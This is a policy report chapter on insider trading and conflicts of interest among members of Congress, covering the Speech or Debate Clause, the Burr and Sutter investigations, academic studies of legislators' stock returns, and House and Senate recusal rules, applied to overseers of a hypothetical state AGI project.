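It is hard to prove what the member heard in the briefing, even in a case that looks fairly easy on paper, because the Constitution restricts the use of a legislator's work as evidence against him. Under the Speech or Debate Clause, senators and representatives "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. The clause descends from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, adopted after kings had long prosecuted their critics in Parliament. American courts have extended it to votes, committee reports, hearings and much of the work of gathering information for legislation. It also protects aides when they do this work for members.

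The SEC ran into the clause in its first major investigation of insider trading linked to Congress. On April 1, 2013, a federal agency was about to announce the rates that Medicare would pay private health insurers. Its preliminary figures had implied a cut of 2.3 percent in certain payments, and the final ones implied a rise of 3.5 percent. The events of that afternoon come from the *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2015) of Judge Paul Gardephe, who heard the dispute:

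| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3:00 p.m. | Brian Sutter, a senior aide on the House Ways and Means Committee's health subcommittee, discusses the announcement by phone with a lobbyist, according to the lobbyist |
| 3:11 p.m. | The lobbyist emails an analyst at a brokerage that a deal on the rates is coming |
| 3:40 p.m. | The analyst sends a report to nearly 200 clients |
| By 3:52 p.m. | Shares in the insurer Humana have risen about 7 percent |
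| 4:15 p.m. | The agency publishes the rates |

Sutter told investigators he didn't recall discussing the announcement with the lobbyist. The SEC believed he might have been a source of the leak, and in May 2014 it subpoenaed his testimony and records from both him and the committee. Both refused to comply. The House's lawyers called the inquiry a "remarkable fishing expedition for congressional records" (The Intercept, 2015) and argued that talking to lobbyists was a normal part of a committee's work.

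Gardephe ruled partly for each side in November 2015. He rejected the argument that Congress was altogether immune from the subpoenas. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he found that the STOCK Act had waived any such immunity. The committee had to hand over records of what Sutter told the lobbyists, because passing information to outsiders is not a legislative act. It also had to produce records of attempts to pressure the Medicare agency. But it could withhold documents that showed staff collecting information for possible legislation, including information from the agency or lobbyists.

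The committee appealed, and Gardephe put his order on hold in the meantime. In November 2016 the two sides agreed on a procedure for the SEC to review documents, and the committee dropped its appeal, according to *U.S. congressional panel, SEC reach deal in insider trading probe* (Raymond, 2016). The dispute formally ended in January 2017, almost four years after the leak, having settled very little about who could see which documents in future investigations.

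Appeals courts still disagree about whether the clause lets Congress withhold legislative documents from investigators or only stops prosecutors from using them as evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has taken the first view. Two others, covering parts of the mid-Atlantic and the West, have taken the second, and one of them warned that corrupt members could otherwise escape investigation just by citing the clause. Gardephe sided with the Washington court. He pointed out that prosecutors had convicted many corrupt legislators without such documents, because the crime in a bribery case is taking the money, which is not a legislative act.

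That argument is weaker for insider trading. The corrupt bargain in a bribery case is usually made outside the legislative process, but insider-trading prosecutors must prove what the member knew, and he may have learned it in a committee briefing that the clause protects. They can still use his calls to a broker, his texts to a relative, or anything else he said to outsiders. If he sold his shares and told nobody why, the trade may look suspicious, but prosecutors may have no usable evidence of what he knew.

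### Using classified evidence in court

In a case about a state AGI project, prosecutors would also have to deal with secrets in open court. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets the procedure for criminal trials. The defendant must say in advance which classified facts he intends to reveal, and a judge decides in a closed hearing whether they are relevant. The government can then offer the jury an unclassified summary. If the judge finds the summary unfair to the defendant and the government still refuses to release the facts, the judge can dismiss the charge.

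In the chip example, prosecutors might offer to tell the jury only that the member learned of "a planned change in a government purchase". His lawyers would reply, with some justification, that nobody can judge whether the change was material without knowing how many chips were involved and how firm the plan was. The agency running the project would then have to choose between disclosing those details and letting him avoid conviction, and it might well prefer to avoid a trial that would confirm the project exists.

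A civil suit by the SEC would not avoid the problem. The 1980 law doesn't apply to civil cases, and if the government asserted its state-secrets privilege over the briefing, the court would normally exclude that evidence, even if the SEC needed it to win.

### Senator Burr's stock sales

The best-known investigation under the STOCK Act concerned Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican. When COVID-19 began to spread, he chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which has access to classified information, and also sat on the health committee. He was one of three senators who voted against the STOCK Act when it passed the Senate in February 2012.

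On February 12, 2020, Burr put about $1.2 million into a fund that holds US Treasury securities, which investors often buy when they expect the market to fall. The next day, he told his broker to sell more than $1.6 million of stock from an account he owned with his wife. The market crashed a week after the sale. The FBI estimated in an affidavit that he had avoided $87,000 in losses, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Less-redacted search warrant records shed new light on investigation* (2022).

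Burr's brother-in-law, Gerald Fauth, sold stock the same day. The SEC (2021) said in a court filing that Burr called Fauth shortly after placing his own trade, and that Fauth called a broker one minute later. The call between Burr and Fauth lasted 50 seconds. ProPublica reported from the unsealed documents that a witness told the FBI Fauth sounded hurried and said he knew a senator.

Burr said that he had relied "solely on public news reports", particularly CNBC's health and science coverage from Asia. This is plausible, since the virus was already major news and anyone following the reports from China could have decided to sell. But a person who apparently helped carry out the sale did not remember him mentioning CNBC. That person recalled Burr talking about the virus's effect on supply chains and the risk to the market from Bernie Sanders's success in the Democratic primaries, which are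 also reasons an ordinary investor might have given.

Burr had access to classified reports with dire warnings about the pandemic, according to NBC Los Angeles' *SEC Ends Insider Trading Probe of Ex-Sen. Richard Burr and Brother-In-Law* (2023). His committee held a closed briefing on the virus on January 24, but his office would not confirm whether he attended, according to CBS News' *Justice Department closes investigation into Senator Richard Burr over stock sales* (2021). Investigators also found about 32 texts, nearly all related to the pandemic, between Burr and a person whose name remains secret. The FBI told a judge that there was probable cause to believe Burr had traded on nonpublic information from his job. It seized his phone in May 2020, following special procedures because of the Speech or Debate Clause. Burr then stepped aside as committee chairman.

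Probable cause is enough for a search, but a conviction requires much stronger evidence. The Justice Department closed its case without charges on January 19, 2021, President Trump's last full day in office. The SEC continued for two more years, partly because Fauth had resisted a subpoena to testify, and closed its investigation in January 2023 without acting against either man. Neither agency publicly explained its decision, so it is unclear how much the constitutional problem or the classified reports mattered. The evidence may have been too weak. The Justice Department also investigated Senators Dianne Feinstein, Kelly Loeffler and Jim Inhofe over their trades in the same period and closed those cases without charges, according to ABC11.

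Burr's defense that he relied on public news would be harder to use in a case about a secret AI program. Thousands of public articles discussed the virus in February 2020, but there would be few or none about a classified change of chip supplier. However, the secrecy would also make it harder for prosecutors to present their evidence at trial.

### Prosecutions so far

As of late 2026, no member of Congress has been prosecuted under the STOCK Act. Willkie and the Campaign Legal Center's *Congressional Stock Trading and the STOCK Act* both report no such cases. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants Congress to ban members from trading stocks, blames a lack of enforcement. The absence of prosecutions would also be expected if members rarely traded on inside information, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

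In 2018, prosecutors used the older law to charge a sitting member of Congress, New York Republican Chris Collins, with insider trading. Collins sat on the board of an Australian drug company. When its chief executive told him that an important clinical trial had failed, he called his son, who sold his own shares. Collins pleaded guilty in 2019, and President Trump pardoned him in 2020. Because Collins had learned the news as a company director, prosecutors could rely on his duty to the company and did not need the duty in the STOCK Act.

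Leaks from executive agencies have also been hard to punish. In 2017 the SEC sued four men over an alleged scheme to trade on the government's unpublished plans to cut Medicare payments. One settled, and the SEC (2023) dropped its charges against the other three in November 2023. About a year earlier, an appeals court had ruled in the related criminal case that such plans were not "property" under the fraud statutes prosecutors had used. The ruling did not concern the STOCK Act's duty of trust, but it made the Act more important by removing another way to prosecute similar cases.

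### Late reports and the $200 fee

Members break the reporting rules much more often than prosecutors accuse them of insider trading. Business Insider counted 78 members who failed to report trades properly during the 2021–2022 Congress, or about one in seven.

The standard penalty for reporting a trade late is $200. The House Committee on Ethics (2020) told members that the fee could be as much as $200 for each late transaction, but that it would charge nothing during a 30-day grace period. A House member who learns of a trade late can therefore report it up to 75 days after the trade without owing a fee. A $200 fee is 0.08 percent of a $250,000 sale, and it is the same whether the report is two months or two years late.

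The ethics committees often waive even this, according to Raw Story, which collected members' excuses. Some members blamed their financial advisers, and one blamed problems with the filing website. Baird, who had left Congress by then, compared the excuses to a child's claim that the dog ate his homework.

The Justice Department can seek a stronger penalty against an official who knowingly and willfully fails to report, suing for up to $50,000, a limit that rises with inflation. But deliberate concealment is hard to distinguish from carelessness. In 2022, when the reporting requirement was ten years old, the House Ethics Committee dismissed four cases that the independent Office of Congressional Ethics had sent it. The committee found no clear evidence that the errors were "knowing and willful" and described the members as generally unclear about the rules, according to the law firm Wiley's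 *House Committee on Ethics Dismisses Four OCE Referrals*.

Even so, the reports have been useful. Burr disclosed his February 2020 sale about two weeks after he made it, and journalists found it in his filing. Without the STOCK Act he could have waited until his next annual report, in 2021.

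## Do legislators profit from inside knowledge, and does ownership change their decisions?

Economists have used thousands of disclosure filings like Richard Burr's to study whether members of Congress make unusually good trades, which would suggest that they use inside information. They have also used the filings to study whether members treat a company better when they own its shares.

The answers matter for choosing rules, because a trading ban would address trading on inside knowledge but not the influence of shares that members already own. Most studies of the years since 2004 find that the average member does no better than the market, although one finds very large gains among a few party leaders. Good evidence also shows that members who own shares in an industry are more likely to support it, but it is much harder to show that the shares are the reason.

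### What counts as an unusually good trade

An investor who makes 20 percent in a year may have inside information, or may just have owned stocks when nearly all of them rose. Researchers therefore calculate an abnormal return, the difference between what an investment earned and what comparable investments earned over the same period. If a member's stock rises 20 percent while comparable stocks rise 15 percent, her abnormal return is 5 percentage points.

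The difficulty is deciding what is comparable. The simplest choice is the whole stock market. Several of the studies also use a model by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, which allows for the fact that small companies and cheaply priced companies tend to earn different returns from the rest:

portfolio return − safe return = α + b × (market return − safe return) + s × size + h × value + noise

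The safe return is the return on US Treasury bills. "Size" is the gap between the returns of small and large companies, and "value" is the gap between the returns of companies whose shares are cheap and expensive relative to their accounting value. The numbers b, s and h measure how closely the portfolio follows the market, size and value. The remaining average return is α (alpha), the abnormal return. Inside information would produce a positive alpha, but so can skill or luck.

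The choice of comparison matters a lot for AI stocks. According to Fortune (2025), the stocks that members of Congress hold had recently been beating the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Anyone who owned a lot of chipmakers during the AI boom could have done the same without inside knowledge. A researcher can account for this by comparing a member's chip stocks with other chip stocks, but would then miss some inside trading. If a member bought a chip stock after learning that the government was about to buy more chips from every manufacturer, all the chip stocks might rise together, and her abnormal return would be close to zero.

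### The studies that made Congress look like brilliant investors

Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, studied about 5,700 trades that senators, their spouses and their dependent children made from 1993 to 1998. They built one imaginary portfolio that bought each stock on the day a senator's household did and held it for about a year, and another from the stocks that senators sold.

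The stocks that senators bought beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, or about 10.7 percent a year with compounding. The stocks they sold trailed the market by 0.12 points a month. The study cites earlier research in which corporate insiders trading their own companies' shares beat the market by 0.5 points a month, and ordinary households trailed it by 0.12. Other investors could not have caused the senators' gains by copying their trades, because the trades became public only 5 to 17 months later.

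Four senators made nearly half of the trades, so a few good investors could have produced the result. The researchers tested this by giving every senator who traded equal weight, and the purchases still beat the market. They concluded that trading on an informational advantage was common among these senators. But they also found that senators in office for less than seven years did better than those who had served more than 16. This fits poorly with an informational advantage, because the senior senators would usually have had the more powerful positions.

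Ziobrowski, Boyd and colleagues (2011) then applied the same methods to the House in *Abnormal returns from the common stock investments of Members*. They examined more than 16,000 trades by about 300 members from 1985 to 2001 and found that the purchases beat the market by 55 basis points a month, or roughly 6 percent a year.

These studies persuaded many people that insider trading was widespread in Congress. In *Capitol Losses*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2013) argued that people had misread the studies. The Senate study's most famous figure, a 12 percent annual advantage, came from combining senators' purchases with bets against the stocks they sold, and from giving the most weight to the largest investors and trades. The study reported eight versions of this calculation, and at most three gave results that chance was unlikely to explain.

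A more basic problem with the House study is that the stocks members sold did about as well afterward as the stocks they bought. Someone with good inside information should buy stocks that are about to do well and sell those that are about to do badly.

Eggers and Hainmueller also collected new data for 2004 to 2008. Of the 650 members whose reports they could use, 422 had held or traded listed stocks, with 48,309 trades in all. They applied the earlier method to these trades and found no sign of good timing. They also reconstructed members' daily holdings, which the earlier studies had not done, by working backward through the trades from each year-end report.

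The average member of Congress would have done better in an index fund. A $100 investment that matched the average member's portfolio from the start of 2004 would have been worth about $69 at the end of 2008, after the financial crisis, compared with $80 in a fund tracking the whole market. Members trailed the market by 2 to 3 percent a year. The researchers examined groups including party leaders, committee leaders and members of several powerful committees, and none beat the market by a statistically significant margin. House leaders did especially badly, largely because the Democrat Steny Hoyer owned a single stock that lost almost all its value.

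### Trades since the STOCK Act

The STOCK Act of 2012 gave researchers faster and more detailed reports of legislators' trades. Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2020), in *Relief Rally*, collected 4,378 purchases and 3,881 sales that senators' households reported between 2012 and March 2020. They compared each stock with others of similar size in the same industry. After six months, the stocks senators bought trailed the comparison stocks by 0.17 percentage points. Purchases of $250,000 or more, which should have done best if senators were confident in their information, trailed by 3.9 percent.

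The study also tested whether senators did better in industries their own committees handled, as when a member of the energy committee buys shares in a drilling company. Only 6.5 percent of the trades were in such industries. The purchases among them did about half a percentage point better than other purchases over six months, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In one exception, the stocks that senators sold after a COVID-19 briefing on January 24, 2020 went on to trail the market by 9 percent, while the stocks they bought in the same period trailed it by 3 percent. This was one episode in a market crash, and the virus was already in the news, so it is weak evidence about how senators normally trade. But a briefing would be valuable for trading precisely when it covers important news that other investors haven't yet understood.

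The researchers published a later version in 2022 that also covered the House. Co-author Bruce Sacerdote summarized the trades from 2012 to late 2020 for NPR: "On average, they do average" (Woods and Wong (2024)). He was more careful about individual cases in a comment reproduced on his department's website, Dartmouth Economics: "You cannot rule out that there's some serious insider trading going on."

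*Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) extended the analysis to the portfolios of all members and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023. On average, these portfolios matched the market or did worse. Members tended to own what financial professionals recommended and timed their trades much as small investors on social media did, which is about what one would expect from busy people who listen to their brokers and follow the news.

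Averages can hide a few well-informed traders, and some research has found signs of them. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, by researchers at Boston College, used differences in how members file their reports to identify a group of "Suspicious Politicians" whose trades were consistently more profitable than their colleagues'. Sherwood News describes an academic study in which members made abnormal returns when they bet on a stock to fall, but not when they bet on it to rise. That fits the COVID-19 sales, and a legislator may well hear about an investigation or a canceled contract before investors do.

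Roodman, Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning*, trained a machine-learning model to predict which trades by members of Congress would beat the S&P 500. They used data from 2013 to 2025, including trades, committee seats, lobbying and campaign contributions, to map the connections through which members might get information. In preliminary tests over long periods, the model did better than models without this network of connections. This doesn't show that anyone traded on inside information. Technology stocks beat the index for much of that time, so the model may partly have learned which members tend to buy them.

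### The party leaders

The strongest evidence that powerful members profit from their position comes from *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025). Wei and Zhou studied members who became party leaders, meaning the Speaker, floor leaders, whips (who round up votes) and caucus chairs. They matched each leader with an ordinary member of the same party and chamber, of similar age and length of service. Only 20 leaders had traded stocks both before and after their promotion between 1995 and 2021.

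Before their promotions, the future leaders and their matched colleagues had similarly unimpressive investment returns. Afterward, the leaders' trades outperformed their colleagues' by 47 percentage points a year. On a $250,000 investment, that would be an extra $117,500 in one year, about two-thirds of a member's salary.

*Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025) describes several patterns in congressional leaders' stock trades. Leaders did much better when their party controlled their chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less. After leaders sold a stock, the company was more likely to face a hearing, an investigation or other political trouble. After they bought one, the company won more federal contracts over the next year or two, and a larger share of those contracts was awarded without competition. Their party also became more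 likely to vote for bills that helped the company.

Leaders may also have gotten information from companies. Their trades predicted news that executives would have known in advance, such as a dividend increase, but not surprises like a lawsuit or a competitor's setback. Leaders did particularly well on trades in companies that had given to their campaigns or were headquartered in their home states.

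A gain of 47 points a year is large enough to warrant caution. It is about four times the 12 percent in the Senate study, which was already better than researchers had found for hedge fund managers. With only 20 leaders, a few very profitable investments could account for much of the gain. A promotion may also change other things, such as who manages the family's money. But a new adviser would not easily explain why leaders did better when their party was in the majority, or why they anticipated only the news that executives knew.

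Some of these profits may not have required inside information. If a leader buys a company's shares and then helps it get a contract, her help raises the value of her investment.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People and years | What it followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziobrowski and colleagues | Senators, 1993–1998 | Trades | Purchases beat the market by about 10.7 percent a year |
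| Ziobrowski and colleagues | House members, 1985–2001 | Trades | Purchases beat the market by about 6 percent a year, but so did sales |
| Eggers and Hainmueller | Both chambers, 2004–2008 | Trades and everything members owned | No sign of good timing; holdings trailed the market by 2 to 3 percent a year |
| Belmont and colleagues | Senators, 2012–March 2020 | Trades | Little difference from similar stocks |
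| Chen and Sacerdote | Both chambers, 2012–2023 | Portfolios | Matched or trailed the market |
| Wei and Zhou | 20 party leaders, 1995–2021 | Trades | Beat similar colleagues by 47 points a year |

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different years. Belmont and colleagues suggest that the first Senate study may have discouraged members from trading on inside information by drawing attention to them. The STOCK Act may have had the same effect. They cite a drop in senators' trades from 7,582 in 2010 to 2,475 in 2015, or 67 percent. If the members who stopped trading were the ones using inside information, the later studies would find less inside trading because it had actually declined.

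It also matters whether researchers follow trades, which are the better test of inside information, or whole portfolios, which show whether members are getting rich. In a typical year from 2004 to 2008, the median member's purchases and sales together came to 23 percent of the portfolio's value, so most of what members owned wasn't traded that year. A member could make an excellent trade on inside information and still do badly overall because of stocks she had owned for years.

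The two studies may also seem to conflict over party leaders partly because their methods differ. Eggers and Hainmueller measured everything that leaders owned in one five-year period, and grouped party leaders with committee heads. Wei and Zhou compared party leaders' trades before and after promotion over 26 years. Both could be right, though gains as large as 47 points should show up in almost any study that included the same people.

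Disclosure itself can distort the newer results. The University of Arkansas' *Study* describes research covering 2012 to 2020 in which shares earned higher returns around the date a senator disclosed buying them. If other investors buy because a senator did, the senator's purchase will look well timed even if she had no inside knowledge. Some filings are also hard to read, and *Unreadable Political Trades* finds political connections in them that don't appear in the readable ones. A researcher who leaves out the illegible filings could therefore miss some of the most relevant trades.

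### The problem with linking shares to votes

Researchers can compare how shareholding and non-shareholding members vote, but a difference doesn't prove that shares change decisions, because members choose their own investments. Suppose a representative's district has a large chip factory. She may buy the company's shares because she knows it well, and vote for chip subsidies because thousands of her voters work there. Her shares need not have influenced her vote. Similarly, a member who thinks AI will transform the economy may buy AI stocks and vote to fund AI research for that same reason.

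This is a real possibility, because Eggers and Hainmueller found that members of Congress invest disproportionately in local companies and in companies that give to their campaigns. Committee membership seems to affect their investments less, at least in health care. *Historical trends in health care-related financial holdings among members of Congress* found that over a third of members held health-care investments between 2004 and 2014, but members of health committees were no more likely than other members to hold them.

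The most reliable way to test whether owning shares changes legislators' votes would be to give shares to some of them at random. No one will run that experiment, so researchers have looked for the best substitute.

### Votes on the 2008 bank rescue

In September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, Congress considered a $700 billion plan to rescue it. The House rejected the first bill 228 to 205 on September 29, then passed an amended version 263 to 171 four days later. According to London Business School, about 30 percent of House members owned shares in banks or other financial institutions at the time.

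*The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) found that representatives were almost 60 percent more likely to support the rescue if the crisis affected their personal wealth. For example, if members without such a stake had a 40 percent chance of voting yes, members with one would have a chance of almost 64 percent.

The researchers used several tests to check whether the owners simply had more faith in banks. One test looked at members who had sold their financial stocks before the crisis. These members had presumably once believed in banks too, but they no longer had money at stake. Current ownership was related to how members voted, but past ownership was not. This is fairly good evidence that the money mattered, although some former owners may have sold because they had lost confidence in banks, in which case the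 two groups did not share the same beliefs.

The researchers also compared investors with non-investors who had the same party and ideology, similar campaign donations and similar opposition from voters. The investors were still more likely to support the rescue. Across other votes in the same Congress, members' financial holdings were related only to votes that could affect their wealth. If ownership just reflected a pro-business outlook, it should have been related to more of the votes.

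One test found that the 2008 returns on the pension plans of members' spouses were strongly related to how the members voted. A member might choose bank stocks because she believes in banks, but she can't control how well her husband's pension fund does in a particular year. The finding therefore largely answers the objection that beliefs determine both investments and votes. However, members whose families had just lost retirement savings could have voted differently because they better understood how serious the crisis was.

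An earlier version of the paper, *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, stated that wealth rather than beliefs explained the result. In the published version, Tahoun and van Lent say they can't fully separate personal wealth from beliefs or better information. The more modest conclusion seems right, because their tests make it likely that money influenced some votes but don't show how many it influenced or whether it changed the outcome.

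Members who owned bank shares may have voted for the 2008 bank rescue partly out of self-interest, but the rescue may have been good for the country anyway. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned congressional leaders that without action there might not be an economy by Monday. The conflict of interest was still a problem, because voters had no way to know whether the same members would have opposed a bad rescue.

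### Shares and government contracts

Decisions about contracts are closer to what an overseer of an AI program would do. *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress* (Tahoun 2014) examines whether owning a company's stock helps members exchange favors with it. A company might give to a member's campaign in the hope of getting contracts, but an explicit deal would be bribery, so each side has to trust the other. If the member owns the company's stock, the company has a reason to trust her, because she would lose money by harming it.

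In an earlier draft that covers holdings in 642 companies from 2004 to 2007, Tahoun found that members owned about 33 percent more in companies that gave to their campaigns than in companies that didn't. The estimate accounts for other reasons to own the stock, such as living near the company. Companies whose donations were more strongly linked to members' ownership also received more government contracts, in both number and value. Within an industry, members usually concentrated their holdings in one company and avoided owning several that competed for the same contract.

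When members sold their shares, companies stopped donating to them and lost future contracts, which is especially relevant to rules that would make members sell. This is consistent with the shares having helped maintain a relationship between member and company. But a company in decline might also lose contracts and cut its donations, and members might sell because they could see it was in trouble. The contract results are therefore weaker evidence of influence than the tests on the bank rescue, which used a source of wealth that members did not choose.

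If a member sat on a committee that dealt with the company, their relationship usually continued after she sold her shares. Tahoun argues that a committee seat already gives both sides a reason to cooperate, since they expect to deal with each other for years. If he is right, making overseers sell their shares might not stop the exchange of favors.

### What the public thinks when it finds out

Trading by legislators can do harm even if nobody uses inside knowledge or changes a vote, because people may stop trusting the legislature. Alam and Rai tested this in two online experiments with US participants in January 2025 (*Knowledge of politician stock trading reduces congressional legitimacy*, 2025).

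In the first experiment, 506 people read one of two reports. One described how members of Congress had made large profits from stocks in 2024 and beaten the S&P 500, and the other described where members had gone to college. Those who read about the trading rated Congress as less trustworthy, more corrupt and less legitimate. Their trust ratings averaged 2.42, compared with 3.05 in the other group. They were also less willing to obey laws that Congress passed, though this difference was smaller (4.93 compared with 5.21).

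The second experiment in the Rady School of Management's *Congressional Stock Trading Severely Undermines Public Trust and Compliance with the Law* (2025) tested whether people object to legislators trading stocks only when they profit. Another 664 people read about a fictional legislator, "Congressman Brown". In one version he made a million dollars trading stocks in industries he legislated on, in another he lost a million, and in a third the text didn't mention trading.

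| Average rating | He made money | He lost money | No mention of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in him | 2.22 | 2.53 | 3.75 |
| His legitimacy | 2.80 | 3.03 | 4.35 |
| Willingness to obey his laws | 3.66 | 3.85 | 4.71 |

People disliked the trading almost as much when it failed as when it succeeded, so publicizing the evidence that members are mediocre investors might do little to restore trust.

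The experiments measured what people said right after reading a short text. Someone who says he is less willing to obey the law may still pay his taxes, and the effect may fade within days. The trading report in the first experiment also emphasized large profits that most research does not find for the average member. That emphasis is realistic, however, because news about congressional trading tends to cover the members who did well.

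### What applies to a small cleared committee

Some of these findings would apply fairly directly to the few legislators who learned about a classified state AGI project. If the government used the "Gang of Eight" procedure, those legislators would include the Speaker and the three other top party leaders in Congress, who hold some of the positions that Wei and Zhou studied. The average return for all 535 members would be a poor guide to how these people might trade, and so would Eggers and Hainmueller's results for "powerful committees", a group that did not include Armed Services or Intelligence.

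Influence over military suppliers can also depend on one person. Eggers and Hainmueller cite a study which found that when the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee died, companies in his state lost value and companies in his successor's state gained it. Investors evidently thought a single senator's position was worth money to companies in his state.

The reassuring results about ordinary members may not apply to members of cleared committees. Eggers and Hainmueller think few members trade on secrets because they could lose their reputations and their seats if caught. That threat works best when journalists can compare a trade with a public event. If the event is a classified decision, a reporter who sees that a member sold chip stock has no reason to suspect the timing. A member of a cleared committee could therefore have better information than her colleagues and less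 fear of getting caught.

A legislator who knows about a secret contract might have trouble making money from it. The studies generally look for profits within a year, and the contract might take longer than that to affect the company's share price. If it added a lot to the company's sales, investors would see the revenue even without knowing who the customer was. A smaller contract might never move the price. The studies also cover publicly traded shares, so they offer little guidance about private stakes in AI developers.

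Information might spread beyond the people in the briefing room. *Location Location Location* (2026) cites earlier work in which senators who sat near each other were more likely to co-sponsor each other's bills, and it uses proximity to study whether senators share information about stocks. Members of a small committee who meet often behind closed doors would have even more chances to talk, though they might also watch one another more closely.

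The findings on the bank rescue probably apply to a committee that has to decide whether to expand, pause or end an AGI project. Members with AI shares would have money at stake, just as owners of bank shares did in 2008. But in the bank vote every member had to take a public position that voters could judge. A cleared committee might settle the matter in a closed meeting or a phone call to the agency, which would give members more freedom to favor their own investments. Committee members might also know much more about the project than their colleagues knew about the banks, and even a heavily invested member might decide to stop it after seeing the evidence.

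It would be very hard for researchers to tell whether members of such a committee were making suspicious trades. Suppose 15 members each bought two stocks a year, which was the median for members in the 2004–2008 data. If individual stocks typically end the year 30 percentage points above or below the market, the uncertainty in the average of those 30 purchases would be about:

30 ÷ √30 ≈ 5.5 percentage points

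Researchers usually want a result at least twice as large as this before they rule out chance. With one year of trades, the members would have to beat the market by about 11 points, close to the well-known figure for the Senate in the 1990s. With ten years of trades, an advantage of about 3.5 points a year would be enough, but the project might well be over by then.

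## When must a legislator stand aside?

Studies of the 2008 bank rescue suggest that what members own influences some of their votes. One remedy is recusal, which means standing aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it. The House has had a recusal rule since 1789, but it lets members decide for themselves whether to stand aside and exempts most of the holdings that would matter in AI.

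### The House rule on voting

U.S. House Rule III, clause 1 requires members to vote on every question unless they have a "direct personal or pecuniary interest" in the outcome. *Rules of the House of Representatives* includes official notes on how Speakers have interpreted these words.

According to the notes, the interest must affect the member directly, and not as one of a class. This class exception lets a member who farms vote on farm subsidies, because they go to farmers in general. The House has also read "direct" very narrowly. When it had to decide whether several members were entitled to their seats, each abstained on his own seat but voted on his colleagues' identical cases.

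The member also decides for herself whether the rule applies to her. In one or two early cases, the Speaker ruled that a member should not vote. On all other occasions, including in 2009, Speakers have left the question to the member, and they have said they have no power to take away a member's constitutional right to vote. Most precedents suggest that the House lacks this power too. The House has sometimes excused members from voting because of a personal interest, including five times between 1949 and 1956.

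### Voting on a purchase of Nvidia chips

Suppose a representative owns $250,000 of Nvidia stock, and the House votes on a bill that provides $10 billion to buy AI chips for a state AGI project and lets the Pentagon choose the supplier. The bill affects Nvidia, AMD and any other chipmaker that could compete for the money. The House Committee on Ethics' *In the Matter of Allegations Relating to Representative Mike Kelly* (2025) explains that members may vote on legislation that affects a class of companies, rather than a specific company in which they have a financial interest. The representative may therefore vote, even if everyone expects Nvidia to get most of the money.

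If the bill named Nvidia as the supplier, the committee's distinction suggests that a legislator who owns Nvidia shares should stand aside. She could reply that she is still only one of a class, because millions of other people own shares too. The Speaker would leave the decision to her.

What she should do is less clear if the bill names no company but requires technical features that only Nvidia's chips have. The notes don't specify whether the bill's wording, which is open to any supplier, matters more than its practical effect of benefiting one. This problem might arise often with secret projects, since few companies would have both a suitable product and the necessary security clearances.

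The House might also never vote on the chips separately. If the purchase were one line in a defense bill worth more than $1 trillion, hardly anyone would expect her to abstain from the whole bill.

### Doing more than voting

Rule III applies to votes on the House floor, but an overseer can do much more for a company by shaping a bill in committee or phoning the agency that awards the contracts. The House's ethics manual says that sponsoring a bill, taking part in a committee's action and contacting an executive agency all "entail a degree of advocacy above and beyond that involved in voting". It advises a member whose own finances are at stake to use "added circumspection" and ask the ethics committee for guidance first, but it doesn't forbid her to go ahead.

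The case of Mike Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican, shows how the House Committee on Ethics applies these standards. Cleveland-Cliffs had said it might close its steel plant in Kelly's district, and in early 2020 he was seeking tariffs to protect the plant. On April 28 his staff learned that the Commerce Department would open an investigation that could lead to tariffs, and that the plant would stay open. The next day his wife, Victoria, bought 5,000 of the company's shares for $23,075. She sold them in January 2021 at a profit of $64,476. Kelly kept working for the tariffs while she owned the shares.

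The committee could not establish whether she had traded on inside information, partly because she refused to be interviewed. It separately considered whether Kelly had a conflict of interest, using factors from an earlier case. The table applies most of those factors to Kelly and to a hypothetical overseer of a state AGI project.

| Factor | Kelly | Imaginary overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the investment | $23,075, in a portfolio of more than $7 million | $250,000, which is most of her savings |
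| Type of investment | Public shares | A private stake |
| Owner | His wife, in her own account | The overseer herself |
| Constituents' interests | The plant provided many local jobs | The lab employs nobody in her district |
| Other members' involvement | An Ohio colleague with a similar plant worked with him | She acts alone |
| Public oversight of the decision | None before the investigation began | None |
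| Who benefits | Two plants of one company | One lab |
| Effect on the investment | Little apparent effect on the share price | A contract could double its value |

The committee found no clear conflict of interest in Kelly's case. It thought a reasonable person would conclude that he was working for his constituents, and he had helped the company both before and after his wife bought the shares. The overseer would have a much weaker defense, because almost every factor that helped Kelly would count against her.

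Although Kelly had not clearly broken the conflict-of-interest rules, the committee formally rebuked him for failing to take its investigation seriously. His wife had bought more of the company's stock during the investigation, and he had disclosed the purchase late and failed to answer questions about it. The committee also said the couple should sell their shares before he took any further official action directly related to the company.

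It recommended selling because the plant was so important to Kelly's work that it would be unreasonable to expect him to stop helping it. An overseer whose project depended on one lab would be in the same position, because she could hardly stand aside from every decision that affected the lab without giving up most of her job.

Asking for advice beforehand can protect a member. In 2014 the ethics committee cleared another representative, Tom Petri, largely because he had repeatedly asked for its guidance and mostly followed it. A member of a committee that handles classified information might have trouble asking, since the ethics staff may not have clearance to hear about the decision that worries her. Enforcement can also come too late to be much use. The ethics committee published its report on Kelly four years after it received the case, and a state AGI project might be finished in that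 time.

### The Senate's rules

Senators also decide for themselves whether to stand aside. Normally, a senator who declines to vote when the clerk calls his name must explain why, and the Senate then decides whether to excuse him. But under U.S. Senate Rule XII, a senator who believes that voting would be a conflict of interest may decline to vote, in committee or on the floor, though the rule does not require him to.

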